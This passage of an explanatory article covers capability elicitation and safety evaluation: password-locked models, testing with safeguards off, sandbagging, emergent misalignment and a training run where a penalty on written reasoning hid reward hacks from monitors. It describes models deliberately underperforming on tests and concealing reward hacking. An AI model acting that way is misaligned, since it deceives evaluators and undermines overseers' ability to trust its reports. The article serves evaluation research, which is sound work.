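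Disabling heads gave less consistent results. Park and colleagues disabled about five to ten of the newly active heads in two distilled models and tested them on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of four problems. Disabling the new heads shouldn't have helped if they were a dedicated reasoning mechanism.

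In the smaller model, disabling heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four mathematics and science tests to zero. The same kind of intervention raised the larger model's AIME score to 50%. A head that researchers identify through one task can therefore be essential to another, which makes a further experiment hard to interpret. Disabling about ten heads that had become active during supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered every score, but the damage may have been general rather than specific to reasoning.

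The way the researchers mapped the circuits adds to the uncertainty. They contrasted the typical opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the opening a base model would give, so some of the new heads may have more to do with this style of writing than with mathematics. Reasoning training evidently changes which components a model relies on, but the experiments don't establish that it creates new mechanisms for solving problems.

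A large difference in performance needn't involve separate components. Qwen3-8B, whose written-out reasoning can be switched on or off, solved 80% of the AIME problems with reasoning on and 30% with it off. Park and colleagues found no attention heads that were active only when reasoning was on, but many that were active only when it was off.

### Which constraints come apart from capabilities

A constraint is separable in one sense if someone can change it and leave the capability largely intact. In a stronger, physical sense, it is separable if it has its own parts of the network. System prompts and output filters are physically separate from the weights. The wrapper in the letter-counting networks was nearly separate from the rest of the network, since deleting a few neurons removed it and restored the old ability.

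Refusal in the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models is separable only in the weaker sense, and imperfectly. A little training can change how often a model refuses much more than it changes general test scores. But no one has found a component in these models that is used only for refusal. The weights that produce refusals of harmful requests also produce refusals of harmless ones, safety refusals share much of their internal pattern with admissions of ignorance, and the directions that alignment changes most are also used in ordinary learning.

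Data filtering keeps a model from learning a capability, so there is nothing to separate from a constraint. Gradient routing confines what the model learns about a subject to a part of the network that can be removed. Ordinary post-training doesn't control which parts of the network change, so there is little reason to expect it to keep a constraint in one place.

It is unknown how far these findings extend to the largest models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing what underlies them as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions. The studies of refusal count refusals or rate how harmful the replies are, but a model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong answers. To show that the capability survived refusal training, researchers would also have to check whether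 the answers are as good as they were before it.

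## Evaluating models with their constraints lifted

Evaluators can't check whether a model's answers are as good as they were before refusal training if the model refuses to answer, so they first switch off its constraints or train them away. If the model still does badly, it may lack the capability, or the evaluators may have failed to elicit it. To find out how often elicitation fails, researchers have tried it on models in which they had hidden a capability themselves.

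### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They fine-tuned a capable model to give good answers to prompts with the password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. An evaluator who doesn't know the password sees only the weak performance.

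The researchers count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Because they knew the password, they could measure each model's full performance and compare it with what an elicitation method recovered. Evaluators of ordinary models can't make this comparison because they don't know the model's full performance.

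The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. On tasks that needed a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked program contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise.

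Training on examples from one branch of mathematics also fully restored performance in the others. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, examples of one improved the other too, often even when each subject had its own password. But training on a kind of problem the model hadn't been locked on wasn't very effective, which is a concern for anyone who has to use harmless substitutes for a dangerous task.

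The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. Their result makes a low score on such a test less reassuring.

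### Rewards without examples

Evaluators who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them, and can then use reinforcement learning. One method Greenblatt and colleagues tested was expert iteration, which they ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random.

Suppose the locked model gets 1% of problems right. A round then produces about 6 correct answers, roughly a tenth of the 64 answers the model trains on. If its success rate rises to a tenth as well, the next round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. A model that gets one problem in 10,000 right will produce no correct answers in about 94% of rounds, and in those rounds it will train on wrong answers picked at random.

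In experiments on models trained to hide a capability unless given a password, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that could hardly do the problems. When the researchers instead trained a model to produce random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning couldn't recover the capability. All these models had the capability, so if reinforcement learning fails to bring out a capability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

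### Locks that are harder to open

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built tougher locks using circuit breaking, which scrambles a network's internal response to a subject. They compared prompting and fine-tuning with steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the network's internal activity.

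On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. An evaluator who tested prompts on the multiple-choice questions and then relied on them for programming would have badly underestimated that model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible and report that combining techniques seems to help.

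Deliberately hidden capabilities may be easier to recover than naturally latent ones. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, which a little training can remove, whereas a natural failure could depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong behaviour specially for each task before hiding it, so it may have been easier to recover than an ability that had never been specifically trained. Their locked models usually made poor attempts at the task, which reinforcement learning could improve on. It would have much less to build on in a model that had never attempted the task in any recognisable way.

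They had added their locks after pretraining, so they also tested locks that were present from the start of training. In a toy task, networks with 18 million parameters had to apply a chain of simple functions to a row of digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Networks that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it through fine-tuning, but all of them eventually unlocked with fairly few examples. This suggests that the main results aren't just a product of shallow locks, although a toy network can't show how much harder a natural lock in a large model would be to remove.

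### What evaluators switch off

Evaluators of real models often start by prompting a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers can use the same helpful-only model for many tests, while fine-tuning for a particular capability takes more work because each test needs its own examples or rewards. Evaluators can also switch off the filters around a model, which leaves its parameters unchanged. But a helpful-only model has different parameters from the deployed one, so its score is only indirect evidence about what the deployed model can do.

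Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses what the model could contribute to misuse separately from how well its safeguards resist attack. This separation is useful because a single risk score for the protected system could stay low while the underlying model became much more dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

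Twelve successes in a row can hardly be luck. If the runs were independent, a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. But the result applies to the test conditions, which were easier than breaking into a well-defended company because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public would also face the safeguards that were turned off for the test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off and never succeeded, so the safeguards can't explain the difference between the models.

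Test results from a model with its safeguards off can matter to people who will never use it that way. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the model's result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Other developers may release models with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, so defenders need to prepare for what those models could do.

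The computing budget is another test condition. In an earlier evaluation, AISI plotted progress through a 32-step simulated attack against the number of tokens a model had used, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Comparing one model's score at 10 million tokens with another's at 100 million would mix the effect of the budget with the difference in ability.

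Developers also have to decide what to do before the evidence is complete. OpenAI says Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" its Critical level of cyber capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards. This approach places the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the capability is absent.

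### When a test can set an upper limit

If a model passes a test, it can do at least that well under those conditions. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper limit on how well it could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* works out what would have to be true for a test to provide one. To estimate this limit, evaluators choose a measure of harm, build a task that resembles the harmful one, get the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate to deployment.

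If the concern is that people will misuse the model, evaluators need a red team (a group that plays the attacker) with at least as much skill and time as the real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors could plausibly outdo lone terrorists. No team can stand in for all the researchers who will improve fine-tuning methods over the next few years, so evaluators have to repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating them helps only while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can then still react to a bad result.

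The harder case is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. Redwood Research argues that prompting a helpful-only model works if its training has removed the reasons it might underperform. A general reluctance to do harm would show up often during that training, so the training would probably remove it. But a model that held back only on a few important tests might never do so during training, so the training would not correct it.

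The developer would then need other evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. For example, the model might be unable to think of sandbagging, its scores might fit the trend from smaller models, or it might do better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. Redwood Research judged that models at the time could barely reason about deceiving a tester. That is much less reassuring now, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

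Fine-tuning for the capability can remove sandbagging, but only if the model also sandbags on the training problems. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the others. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training will not affect the sandbagging. Splitting the tasks at random doesn't help much when there are only ten.

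The training signal must also reward the model's best possible performance, which human examples may not do. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like people could make them worse. A model might also detect that it didn't write the examples, imitate them faithfully during training, and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems, but a model could deliberately avoid trying its best strategies. Training would then have no successes to reinforce, as with the worst of the password-locked models.

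Redwood Research gives a good reason to expect fine-tuning to work in ordinary cases. "Do not sandbag" is a simple change, like "do not refuse", and removing refusals takes very few examples. The password-locked models support this, and tests with other kinds of hidden capability would support it further. But researchers can check whether a method recovers a capability only if they have another way to make the model show it, so they can't build such a test for a capability nobody has observed. An upper limit on a model's capabilities from elicitation is therefore a judgement that depends on the assumptions about training and sandbagging, and it becomes less secure as models become able to do things their evaluators can't demonstrate.

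### Elicitation that teaches

Strong elicitation can also produce the opposite error by teaching the model the capability it was supposed to reveal. Redwood Research points out that even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever its prompt contained the date 2024. A model's success after training on that task would show only that the skill is easy to teach.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by making the training problems less like the test problems, but that makes it easier for the model to hold back only on the test problems. Fine-tuning shows whether a model would succeed if it tried, but only when the training changes how often the model tries and not how well it does when it tries. The score doesn't show which of these changed.

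One check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the capability, as in the relearning experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues ran a different check. They fine-tuned their locked models on the same kind of weak answers the models already gave, and were surprised that scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A small gain after fine-tuning may therefore have little to do with the quality of the examples.

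This error hardly matters if the concern is people who have downloaded the weights, since they can run the same fine-tuning. But a score that depends on new learning overstates what people who can only send prompts could get from the model.

### When a damaged model looks like a malicious one

Evaluators who study dispositions can similarly mistake a loss of competence for worse behavior. This is a particular problem in research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's competence, which may lead it to make false statements or fail to notice that a request is dangerous.

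Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe a benchmark designed to separate the two. They fine-tuned 8 open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, they report

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

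This is the rise divided by the largest possible rise. A change from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, and so does a change from 60% to 80%.

Twelve of the 13 datasets also had a control model, fine-tuned with the same prompts, settings and random seed but with good answers in place of bad ones. These controls showed almost no rise in bad behaviour. The misalignment therefore came from the answers in the training data, not from the subject of the prompts or fine-tuning in general. But bad answers might damage a model's competence more than good ones do, so the controls can't rule out a loss of capability.

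Domingues and colleagues measured capability separately, averaging the change in scores on three tests, which covered science knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. If the average falls by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises, they flag the result as possibly confounded. Two models lost more than five points on average across all the datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest rise in misalignment, 0.565, so part of that rise may reflect lost competence. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but its misalignment rose by only 0.217. No other model lost more than 1.7 points, yet Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment still rose by 0.306, so lost capability can't explain the whole effect.

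The flag is a sensible but coarse warning. If a model lost 14 points on instruction following and nothing on the other two tests, its average would fall by only 4.7. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that three general tests could also miss a loss of the specific knowledge needed to answer a question about deception or hallucination. The scoring also leaves out incoherent answers. For Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, so its misalignment score is based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

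In their experiments, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, with an average rise of 0.001. It could be very resistant to misalignment, or its unusual architecture could explain the result, because the adapters used for fine-tuning could change the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Someone who used the same adapters to elicit a hidden capability from this model might miss it for the same reason.

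A change in disposition can also look like lost knowledge. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions of the same kind. But when given a choice between answers, it still assigned higher probabilities to the true ones, and its MMLU score hardly fell. An evaluator who saw only the written answers could conclude that the training had erased the model's knowledge. The evidence from inside the network was less clear, because a truthfulness probe was worse at distinguishing the wrong answers from true ones after training.

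### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back or cheating. That works only if the reasoning reflects what the model does, and a constraint can change the reasoning without changing the behaviour. Google found an example in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The run penalised reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, and the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

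Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working well.

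If the 26% rise reflects the actual number of hacks, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but in far fewer words. A monitor that counts suspicious terms would therefore be more misleading than one that looks for any admission.

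In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it affected the hacking itself, which might have increased anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model made an honest attempt, although a stated plan to do badly would be strong evidence that it didn't.

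### Reading four scores

Suppose a developer gives four versions of a model the same 200 short-answer questions about dangerous chemistry, with the same tools and token limit. In this invented example, the base model gets 22% right, the helpful-only model 58%, the helpful-only model after fine-tuning on similar questions 71%, and the deployed system 6%.

| Difference | What it estimates | What confounds it |
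|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only minus base: 36 points | The gain from post-training without refusals | Badly formatted answers from the base model; practice on similar questions |
| Fine-tuned minus helpful-only: 13 points | Capability that prompting missed | New learning from the fine-tuning examples |
| Helpful-only minus deployed: 52 points | The combined effect of refusals, filters and system prompt | Other differences in training between the two models |
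| Fine-tuned minus deployed: 65 points | What someone with the weights could gain over a user of the product | The attacker's data and skill may be better or worse than the evaluator's |

If five worked examples in the prompt raise the base model's score to 45%, then 23 points of the 36-point gain from post-training came from showing the model how to answer. The other 13 could come from new knowledge or from correct answers that the base model gives only rarely. Sampling the base model many times on each question would help distinguish these two explanations.

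The 13-point gain from fine-tuning could mean that the helpful-only model was holding back, or that it learned new chemistry from the examples. The size of the gain is also uncertain. With 200 questions, the 95% range for the difference would run from about 4 to 22 points if the two sets of results were independent. The developer could also give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never saw the chemistry in pretraining. If that model went from 4% to 14%, most of the 13 points could be new learning. Subtracting 10 from 13 wouldn't reliably show how much the helpful-only model had held back, because a model that already knows some chemistry may learn more from the same examples. The evidence for sandbagging would be far stronger if the helpful-only model had gone from 8% to 71% after ten examples while the other model gained nothing.

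The developer can break down the 52-point gap between the helpful-only model and the deployed system by changing one constraint at a time. Suppose the deployed model scores 31% with its filter off and its system prompt still in place, and the helpful-only model scores 9% behind the same filter. The filter then lowers the deployed model's score by 25 points and the helpful-only model's by 49. The drops differ because the filter and the deployed model's refusals stop many of the same answers.

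The 27-point gap between the two models with no filter could also partly reflect damage to the chemistry skill itself. The developer can check by briefly training the deployed model to stop refusing, using examples that contain no chemistry. If it then scores close to 58%, the refusal training left the skill largely intact. If it stops refusing but stays near 31%, either its answers got worse during refusal training or it is deliberately giving poor ones. The next test would be to fine-tune it on a few good chemistry answers.
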